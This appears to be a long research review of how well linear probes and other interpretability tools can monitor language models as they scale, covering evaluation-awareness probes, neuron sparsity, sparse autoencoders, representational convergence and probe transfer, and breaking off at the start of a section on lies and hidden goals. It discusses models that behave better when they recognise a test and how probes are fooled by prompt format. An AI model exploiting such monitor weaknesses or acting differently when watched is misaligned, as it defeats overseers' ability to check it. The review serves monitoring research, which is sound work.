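Evaluation awareness is a model's internal distinction between tests and real use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than afterwards. Linear probes read this distinction better in larger models, according to a power law that Chaudhary and colleagues fitted to 15 models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no such law in 11 models.

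The two studies used nearly the same method. For each layer, they built a difference-of-means probe from 203 pairs of test and deployment prompts written for the purpose. They then scored 400 prompts from another dataset, averaging over tokens, and reported the best layer. Manek also asked each model whether each prompt came from a test.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
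|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 38% | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 43% | 0.515 |

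With 200 prompts of each kind, the sampling error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.024. Gemma 2's drop of 0.17 is too large to be chance, while the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models is well within sampling error. Gemma 2's answers got worse as its probe scores fell, as we'd expect if probe scores depend on the model's knowledge, but answer quality and probe scores don't move together in Qwen2.5.

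Both studies found no rise with size in Qwen2.5, the only family they share. Chaudhary and colleagues left these models out of their fit because they suspected that Qwen models had seen test data in training. Manek checked for this by having models complete the test prompts and by measuring how well they predicted the text, and saw no sign of memorisation. Chaudhary and colleagues name only ten models in the four families they kept: five sizes of Gemma-3, two each of Llama-3.1 and Phi-3, and one GPT-OSS model. Only Gemma-3 has enough sizes to show a trend, and its largest model was an outlier. The power law therefore rests mostly on comparisons between families, which also differ in training.

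The studies may also have measured different things. Chaudhary and colleagues used the distance of AUROC from 0.5, so a probe that ranks prompts backwards counts as much as one that ranks them correctly. Manek treated deployment prompts as the positives, although the probe's direction points towards tests, so an AUROC above 0.5 means that the probe ranks prompts backwards. Suppose a model's AUROC under Manek's scoring is 0.20 at layer 10 and 0.65 at layer 30. The highest AUROC is at layer 30, but the greatest distance from 0.5 is at layer 10. If Manek took the highest value, the two methods could give different strengths and locations for the signal. Using a probe as a monitor also requires knowing in advance which way its scores run, and neither measure tests that.

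The early peak in Qwen2.5 14B may come from vocabulary, which is a simpler explanation than Manek's suggestion that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly and so make it available earlier. The model has 48 layers, so a depth of 2% is the first layer, and Manek read activations before each layer's computation. Those activations are just token embeddings, which don't depend on the surrounding text. Averaged over the prompt, the probe's score therefore depends only on which tokens the prompt contains and how often.

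Prompt format can mislead these probes too. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests. The probe classified 94.5% of chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions as tests, and it missed every test item written as conversation. With both kinds of prompt added to its training data, it misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten chat requests and caught all the conversational test items. But those test items all came from one dataset that was also in the training data, so the probe may have learned that dataset's style.

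Qwen2.5 would suit a decisive test because it comes in many sizes. The test and deployment prompts would have to match in format and style and come from sources not used to train the probe. Researchers would fix the layer and the sign of the direction using separate prompts, publish the scores at every layer, and check whether each probe beats one that uses only token embeddings. If scores rose with model size under these conditions, that would support Chaudhary and colleagues, at least for this family. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers part of this design. With prompt pairs matched for style, its probes reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models tested, but no family had more than two sizes.

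## Whether concepts become sparser

When researchers call a model "sparse", they may mean that few neurons carry each concept, or that few concepts are active in each text. The number of active concepts matters more for linear monitoring because it affects interference, whereas a linear monitor can read a concept spread over any number of neurons. It still helps when a concept is carried by only a few neurons, because an auditor can check what else those neurons respond to, and a probe with five weights is far less able to memorise its training texts than one with 5,000.

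### Searching for the neurons behind a concept

Each layer contains a block of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream h and passes it through a nonlinear function σ. It then adds its own fixed direction v to the residual stream, in proportion to the result:

a = σ(u · h + c)

h′ = h + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Because σ acts on each neuron separately, training may line concepts up with single neurons. σ does not act on the residual stream this way, so there is no reason to expect a concept to occupy only a few of its entries. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* therefore looks for sparsity among neurons, whereas most monitors read the residual stream.

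Their method, k-sparse probing, fits an ordinary linear probe with at most k nonzero weights. Here k is the number of neurons, not the number of active concepts. Finding the best k neurons is hard because there are so many combinations. A layer of Pythia 6.9B has 16,384 neurons, which makes about 10¹⁹ possible sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues mostly used a shortcut in which they fitted a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and refitted it on the rest, repeating this from 256 neurons down to one. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are real positives) with recall.

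"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" probed seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 concepts. On average, concepts became sparser as the models grew. The trend was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. Parts of speech and compound words barely changed, and some simple text properties, such as capitalisation or white space, seemed sparsest in the smallest models.

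Gurnee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed result. First, even small models learn common concepts such as parts of speech, so scale changes these little, while rarer concepts get dedicated neurons only in larger models. Second, a larger model can split a concept into narrower ones. A small model might have a single neuron for words in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capitals then needs more neurons in the larger model.

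The average trend is also somewhat uncertain, because each model's published score comes from whichever layer did best on the test data, which favours models with more layers. Larger models are also more likely to contain a neuron that matches the labels by chance. A random on/off neuron has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching 20 labels. If neurons were independent, we'd expect 0.01 such matches among the 12,000 neurons in the smallest model and 0.5 among the 524,000 in the largest. Five or six more labels would cancel this difference, so it matters only when labels are very scarce.

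False alarms are a more serious problem for a monitor that reads one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that picked out a compound word such as "prime factors" almost perfectly on the probe's test data, but also fired on many unrelated phrases in a much larger body of text. Adding up the activations of three neurons that responded to "social security" separated the phrase from nearly everything else, because the neurons' other triggers differed. Another neuron scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score.

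Individual neurons also matter less in larger models. Switching off one neuron for French raised the 70M model's prediction error on French text by 8%, but switching off a similar neuron in the 6.9B model raised it by only 0.2%. A larger model may therefore rely mostly on other neurons for a concept even when one neuron matches it well.

### Forty components instead of 4,096 numbers

A concept can also be compact without being sparse in neurons. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, and shrank them by describing each activation with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Each component mixes all the entries of the activation, so a probe with 40 weights uses 40 mixtures rather than 40 neurons.

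In Llama-3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, the ambition probe with 40 components was at least 75% accurate at all three layers tested, compared with 50% for guessing. The table compares three models at layer 15.

| Model | Width | 20 components | 40 components | 80 components | Full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 77% | 80% | 83% | 91% |
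| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |

Forty components give nearly the same accuracy in the largest model as in the smallest, so the two models need about as many components. The share of the model's width that these components make up falls from 4.5% to 1% because the largest model is wider. Compressing to forty components lowers accuracy slightly more in the largest model, by 13 percentage points compared with 11. The models come from three different families, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. The task may also be too easy to reveal a trend, because averaging Llama's token embeddings gives 87% accuracy.

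### What larger dictionaries find and miss

Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons looked too messy to use. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs and turned to learned dictionaries instead. The simplest kind of sparse autoencoder computes a strength f for each dictionary entry and then tries to rebuild the activation:

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

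ĥ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction of one entry, with length 1. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over many activations to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the other term adds a penalty of λ times the total strength of the entries used. Suppose "red" has the direction (1, 0), "car" has (0, 1), and a red car gives the activation (1, 1). Reconstructing it from the two entries takes strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single "red car" entry with the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. A large dictionary can therefore merge concepts that often occur together, which reduces the number of active entries even though the language model has not changed.

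In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided tuning λ by keeping a fixed number of the strongest entries for each activation and setting the rest to zero. They trained dictionaries on OpenAI models up to GPT-4. For the same number of active entries, larger models needed larger dictionaries to rebuild activations with the same error, and enlarging the dictionary reduced the error more slowly than it did for smaller models. This may be because larger models represent more about each text, which would add interference, or only because they know more rare concepts.

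Even the largest dictionaries lose a lot of the information a model uses to predict text. When the same researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading sparse autoencoder at a single layer usually reduced performance even further, to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

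Dictionaries are most likely to miss rare concepts. In 2024 Anthropic trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. About 65% of that dictionary's entries never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million working entries. A dictionary with N working entries tended to include a concept only if it occurred at least about once in every N tokens. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working entries.

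This is a weakness for monitoring, where the concepts of interest are often rare. A probe trained on labelled examples avoids it because researchers can collect or write as many examples of a rare concept as the probe needs.

### Dictionaries against plain probes

A dictionary could still help a monitor by removing interference from other concepts, because a sparse autoencoder is meant to learn their directions. In 2025, several groups tested whether this helps in practice.

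In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder probes with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on the entries in the autoencoder's dictionary whose activations differed most between positive and negative examples. They tested conditions where sparsity should help most: few labels, wrong labels, very uneven classes, and test texts unlike the training texts. The dictionary probes sometimes performed better on individual datasets. But when the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, adding dictionary probes to the options brought no consistent gain over ordinary methods alone.

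Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts. A plain linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. Probes on a few dictionary entries could fit the training data but did distinctly worse on new kinds of prompt. In *AxBench*, another 2025 comparison, difference-of-means probes also detected concepts better than dictionary entries did.

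These tests mostly used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about whether dictionaries would become more useful at larger sizes. At this scale, either interference does little harm to plain probes or the dictionaries are too incomplete to remove it. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved its focus away from decomposing whole models.

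### The return to single neurons

Other researchers have gone back to studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behavior on one grammar task.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea, as with a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it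 yourself".

A study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The increase from that figure to 90% may not be an effect of scale, because the tools, the models and the standard for "interpretable" all changed. The 90% comes from preliminary audits of one model and depends on how many weak activations the auditor counts. Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. If so, neurons stay readable at very large sizes, but this does not show that they become more readable with scale. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that nobody knows whether the findings apply to laboratories' closed models.

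Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel.

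This neuron does one thing each time it fires, but it would make a poor monitor for password cracking because it would also raise alarms on text about Bible study. The 1% figure therefore doesn't limit how often a single-neuron monitor raises false alarms. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. They could be useful when no labels exist yet.

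*NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the view that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns rather than one. Its method splits each neuron's activity into components before explaining it. In three open models, the resulting explanations predicted neuron activations better than single-pass explanations did.

### How many neurons each token needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate measurement that comes closer to the number of concepts active at once. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts chosen for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's output on any token depends mostly on a small share of neurons, but the result comes from one model.

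inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. This pseudonymous group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep. Two of its results point in opposite directions. In all four families of dense models, which use every parameter for every token, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose.

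| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Interference depends on the number of active concepts relative to the model's width, so the falling share does not by itself show that interference falls. Gemma 3's width grows by a factor of 8.4 from the smallest model to the largest, from 640 to 5,376. If the number of active concepts grew by the same factor as the number of needed neurons, 20.5, typical noise in a monitor's score would rise by a factor of √(20.5/8.4), or about 1.6. That would support the view that larger models are more crowded.

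However, the estimate is fragile. The largest model also has 62 layers, compared with 18 in the smallest, so the number of neurons needed per layer grows only about sixfold. If later layers mostly refine or replace what earlier ones added, sixfold may be the better figure, and noise would fall by about 16%. Several neurons may also add the same concept, so the neuron count may overstate how many concepts are active. Finally, a 2.9% rise in loss is a stricter limit for a better model, since it allows an increase of 0.087 from a loss of 3 but only 0.058 from a loss of 2.

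inneratom-ai also questions how far the Goodfire result depends on where Tigges and colleagues measured. Their model has one shared expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. Counting it raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if the researcher ranks all the neurons together. Expert neurons also look unusually selective on the tokens that the model sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens into groups with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness came from the sorting.

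### People and vision models

The most careful test with human judges found no benefit from scale. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people images that strongly activated a unit in an image model and images that barely activated it, then asked them which of two new images would activate the unit more. If people can learn what a unit responds to, they should choose correctly.

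Across more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units in nine models, interpretability did not improve with model or dataset size. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014, and the latest ones seemed harder.

Cammarata's essay centres on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Cammarata found that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but at least 99% were in a version with an improved architecture and the same size and training data. Cammarata then trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes and judged them broadly legible throughout. A neuron in a smaller version might respond to all cars, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car.

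The two studies reached different conclusions about how readable units are, perhaps because one relied on a specialist exploring the network and the other on participants who saw a few images per unit. Both found that model size makes little difference. In both, people inspected the units by eye, whereas linear classifiers trained on image models improved steadily with scale. Neurons may be the wrong units to show people. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image model, principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did.

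### A comparison across sizes

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several tests of whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether it detects one concept reliably and whether it plays one causal role. The same unit can pass one test and fail another, as the "John" neuron does. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron that mixes concepts doesn't prove superposition, because concepts that don't interfere with each other may still not line up with neurons.

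For monitoring, the most useful experiment would apply k-sparse probing to one modern family, such as the seven Qwen2.5 models, using safety datasets like Wu and Wei's. At each size, researchers would train a probe on all the neurons in a layer and count how many neurons a sparse probe needs to come within, say, 0.02 of the full probe's error. Larger models' better knowledge should help both probes, so a count that falls with size would suggest that concepts are becoming more concentrated. Researchers would need to choose the layer and the neurons on separate data, and test the probes on ordinary text to catch rare false alarms.

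Two controls would make the result much easier to interpret. Repeating the count after randomly rotating the neuron activations would show whether the result is specific to individual neurons or also holds for arbitrary directions. Repeating it on untrained models would show how much of the sparsity comes from the text alone. Cammarata's 90% figure needs a similar comparison, in which judges label neurons without knowing the model's size and follow one fixed rule for weak activations. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of that claim. If it covers several sizes per model family, it could provide the first direct evidence on whether neurons in language models get cleaner with scale.

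## Whether different models come to represent concepts alike

Monitoring a new model normally requires training a new probe. Researchers can often reuse the labelled texts, because labels such as "harmful request" describe the text. But labels for a model's own conduct, such as whether it lied, apply only to that model. If models represent concepts more similarly as they grow, researchers could study a small model closely and transfer its probes to a large new one.

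The linear map that carries a probe over predicts the small model's activation from the large model's on the same unlabelled text:

h_small ≈ M h_large + c

Putting this into the small model's probe, w · h_small + b, gives

s = (Mᵀw) · h_large + (w · c + b)

A linear probe with weights w on a small model can be transferred to a large model using a linear map M that predicts the small model's activations from the large model's. The result is a linear probe on the large model with weights Mᵀw, and it requires no new labels. But because M is fitted to the small model's activations, the new probe also tends to reproduce the small model's mistakes.

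### Two ways to measure similarity

Most research on convergence doesn't carry probes. Instead, it scores how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure, which means that it compares all pairs of inputs. For each model, researchers subtract the average activation and fill a table K with the product h_i · h_j for every pair of inputs i and j. The score is

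CKA = (K_A · K_B) / (|K_A| |K_B|)

where K_A · K_B is the sum of the products of matching entries and |K| is the square root of K · K. CKA is 1 when the two tables are proportional. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure. For each input, researchers list the k closest other inputs in each model, and the score is the average share of the two lists that match.

Suppose two models each give six texts a one-dimensional activation.

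| Texts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Two about cats | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Two about tax | 10, 11 | 20, 21 |
| Two about football | 20, 21 | 10, 11 |

In both models, the nearest neighbour of each text is the other text on its topic, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. CKA is only 0.25, because the topics are in a different order. This order matters to a linear monitor, since a threshold of 15 separates football from the other topics in model A, but in model B football lies between them and no single threshold separates it.

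A probe can transfer between two models even when their CKA is low. If model A varies equally in 100 directions and model B is a copy of A with one direction stretched enormously, their CKA is about 0.1. But a linear map can undo the stretch exactly, so every probe would transfer perfectly.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Their main evidence came from comparing language models with image models. They gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to the image models and the captions to the language models, then took the highest similarity score between their representations over all pairs of layers. More capable language models had higher scores.

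Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of models and found that width and depth inflate such scores. The effect of width is clearest in a formula from Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*. If researchers pair n inputs at random, the average CKA is

√(D_A D_B) / (n − 1)

where D is the effective number of directions in which a model's activations vary. With 1,024 inputs, random pairing gives an average CKA of 0.05 if D is 50 in both models and 0.49 if D is 500. Wider models usually have a larger D, so they can look more alike by chance. The average neighbour overlap under random pairing is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10, whatever the width.

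Depth inflates the highest score across pairs of layers more than it inflates the score of a probe's best layer, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, s.
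2. Shuffle the captions so that each one goes with a random picture. Apply the same shuffle to every layer, recompute all the similarities and keep the highest.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 200.
4. Find the threshold τ that 95% of the scores, including the real one, do not exceed.
5. Replace s with (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or with 0 if that is negative.

Suppose the raw score rises from 0.40 for a small model to 0.50 for a large one, while τ rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The corrected score then falls from 0.20 to 0.09. The test also accounts for chance matches in small samples. In the six-text example, one shuffle in 15 reproduces the perfect neighbour overlap, so even that score would not count as significant.

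After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

### How much of the agreement is local?

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixes up two differences, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The share of links common to two models' trees generally rose with model size, even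 after the permutation correction.

You et al. then gave less weight to a shared link if its length differed between the models. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.39, the tree score kept 35% of its original value and the neighbour score kept 39%. At stricter settings, the scores' rise with model size also flattened. They conclude that models converge in structure, both locally and globally, but much less in geometry.

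The evidence for global structure is weaker than it looks, because the tree measure mostly repeats the local one. In the six-text example, the two trees share three of their five links, and each of those links joins two texts on the same topic. Shi, Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where about 88% of shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour.

Shi, Han and colleagues also question whether global convergence disappears. The threshold τ tends to come from the layers with the highest chance similarity, which may not be those with the highest real similarity. For LLaMA models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, the correction changed the rank correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, although this rests on only three sizes. When they compared models at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the correction did not change the direction of the trend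 in any of four model families.

The local trend can reverse when activations are processed differently. In the BLOOMZ family, halfway through the network, the rank correlation between model size and neighbour overlap changed from 0.84 to −0.92 when Shi, Han and colleagues did not clip extreme activation values. The overlap is also small. With ten neighbours per picture, the median overlap between image and language models was 9.1% among 256 pictures and 0.85% among 16,384, compared with 3.9% and 0.06% by chance. The ten nearest neighbours are closer in the larger set, so overlap requires the models to match on finer distinctions.

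Two language models should be more alike than a language model and an image model, but not all of that similarity comes from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. A high CKA between two language models may therefore reflect their shared architecture.

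### Do scaling laws rule out universal concepts?

In *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, Katta (2024) argues that two popular ideas can't both be true. One is that linear superposition fully explains how models store concepts. The other is that concepts are universal, meaning that models with the same training data and equal performance learn the same ones.

Model B below is twice as wide as model A and has a quarter as many layers. A model's parameter count is roughly proportional to its width squared times its number of layers, so the two have about the same number of parameters. In scaling-law research, performance depended mainly on parameter count and only weakly on shape, so A and B should perform about equally well. If concepts are universal, both models store the same F concepts.

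| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | m | 2m |
| Layers | L | L/4 |
| Dimensions, all layers together | mL | mL/2 |
| Concepts per dimension | F/(mL) | 2F/(mL) |

Model B must pack twice as many concepts into each dimension. A result from compressed sensing implies that storing n concepts, each active a fraction p of the time, requires a width of at least about n × p × ln(1/p). Katta infers that concepts in model B must be active more rarely. But how often a concept is active depends on the text, which is the same for both models, so one of the two ideas must be wrong.

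This doesn't follow, because the formula gives a minimum width and a model may be wider than that. For p = 0.001, it allows about 145 concepts per dimension, ignoring constant factors, so a model that stored 50 per dimension and one that stored 100 would both be within the limit.

The argument also assigns each concept to one layer, although the residual stream carries information from earlier layers to later ones. If every layer held all F concepts, model A would have F/m concepts per dimension and model B would have F/(2m), so the wider model would be less crowded. Two models can also reach the same average error after learning different facts, so equal performance is not evidence of identical concepts. Katta's argument therefore doesn't rule out universal concepts. A monitor requires only that two models share the concept it detects, which is a much weaker condition than universality.

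### Carrying probes between models

The easiest case is a model and its direct successor. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to the assistant versions and to versions trained on another model's reasoning. Although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, AUROC fell by at most 0.011 on new kinds of prompt from the same test suite and 0.015 on prompts from other sources, and in some cases it rose. The successors were the same size as their base models and started from the same weights, so the probes needed no map between the models' representations.

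Researchers need a map to compare activations between models of different sizes, and mapping from large to small is more accurate than the reverse. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) ran a text partway through one Gemma 2 model, mapped the activation into another and let the second model finish the computation. The loss was 8% above the 2B model's own when they mapped from the 9B model to the 2B, and 39% above the 9B model's own when they mapped the other way, partly because a linear map from a narrower space can reach only some of the wider model's dimensions. Applying a small model's probe to a large model uses the more accurate map, because the large model's activations are mapped into the small model's space. Probes that Chen and colleagues transferred from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter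 one had similar accuracy to probes trained on the larger model.

They also used sparse autoencoders to see which features are preserved when mapping between two sizes of GPT-2. Features for sentence structure mostly were, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. The concept a monitor looks for could transfer well or badly too, so each transferred probe needs its own test.

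The most relevant test is in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026). Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on the 7B Qwen2.5 assistant and transferred them to other models using unlabelled text. Their map between models covers only the directions that at least one probe reads. The table gives AUROC for the five main concepts.

| Concept | On Qwen2.5 7B itself | Carried to Qwen2.5 3B | Carried to Qwen2.5 14B | Carried to Mistral 7B |
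|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.972 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.926 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.669 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.820 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.773 |

Transferring the probes from the 7B model to the 14B model lowered AUROC by 0.001 to 0.048. The jailbreaking probe had the largest drop, and its error (1 − AUROC) nearly tripled, from 0.026 to 0.074. The true loss may be larger, since a probe trained on the 14B model itself might beat the 7B model's score. For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes did at least as well as probes trained on 500 labels from the new model. The jailbreaking probe almost failed on Mistral, which has about as many parameters as the original model but comes from another family, so in this test changing family reduced performance more than doubling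 size did.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* mapped truth and sentiment probes between models from three families, all with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The mapped probes kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over chance that the new model's own probe had. The loss matters at a strict threshold. For example, if the model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the mapped probe keeps 85% of its advantage over 0.5, the mapped probe has an AUROC of 0.90. If positive and negative scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate then falls from 63% to 30%. The maps were also much less accurate on the texts about truth and sentiment than on the neutral text used to fit them.

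Results for subtler concepts are weaker. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) transferred hallucination probes between models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a probe trained on a smaller model was applied to a larger one through a plain linear map, AUROC was about 0.61, and a learned map that mixes several layers raised it to only 0.66. Hallucination may be hard to probe in general, but it also depends on what each model has learned, so a probe trained on a small model may not track hallucination in a larger one. According to *Rift* (2026), deception probes also transfer between model families, but less reliably when the prompts have equal lengths, so the probes may partly be detecting prompt format.

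A steering direction can transfer to a much larger model even when most of the larger model's activation can't be recovered with the small model's tools. *VERS* (2026), which covers the widest gap in size, mapped a steering direction from a 1.7B Qwen3 model to larger ones of up to 235 billion parameters. The direction reduced expressions of doubt in the models' reasoning at every size tested. The study also mapped activations from models with 8 and 30 billion parameters into the small model's space, used the small model's tools to translate them into text, and rebuilt the activations from that text. The rebuilt activations kept 33% to 39% of the variance, compared with 63% for the small model's own.

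### What agreement on neighbours is worth to a monitor

If two models agree on which texts are neighbours, a researcher can search either model for texts similar to a known harmful one. But a linear monitor needs a single direction that separates all the positives from all the negatives, and the six-text example shows that perfect agreement on neighbours doesn't guarantee that one exists. Successfully transferring probes between models is much better evidence, and so far this has worked well for broad concepts within one model family.

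Transferring probes from one model to another may also save the least effort on the largest models. Wu and Wei found that harm probes on the largest Qwen2.5 model need few labels, so training a new one there takes little work. Transfer would save more effort for concepts with few known examples in the new model, such as a hidden goal, but it is also least certain to work for those concepts.

None of these studies measures whether probes transfer better as both models grow. The Qwen2.5 family would allow a direct test, because most of its neighbouring sizes differ by a factor of about two. Researchers could transfer probes from each size to the next, from 1.5B up to 72B, and compare each one with a probe trained on the larger model with the same labels. They would need enough unlabelled text to fit the maps between the widest models well, and they should report the share of positives caught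 at 1% false alarms as well as AUROC. If the transferred probes lost less performance at each step, larger models would be converging in a way that helps linear monitors, regardless of changes in CKA or neighbour overlap.

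## Whether the trend holds for lies and hidden goals

Wu and Wei's truth probes classify statements that the model did not write. An operator may care more about whether the model is lying, for example when it denies having a goal that it picked up in training. Such lies are hard to label because the same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another.

Researchers in this area usually define a lie as a statement the model makes while believing it to be false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) questions whether a detector built for falsehoods also detects deception, since models can mislead people with true statements.

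### An early result and its correction

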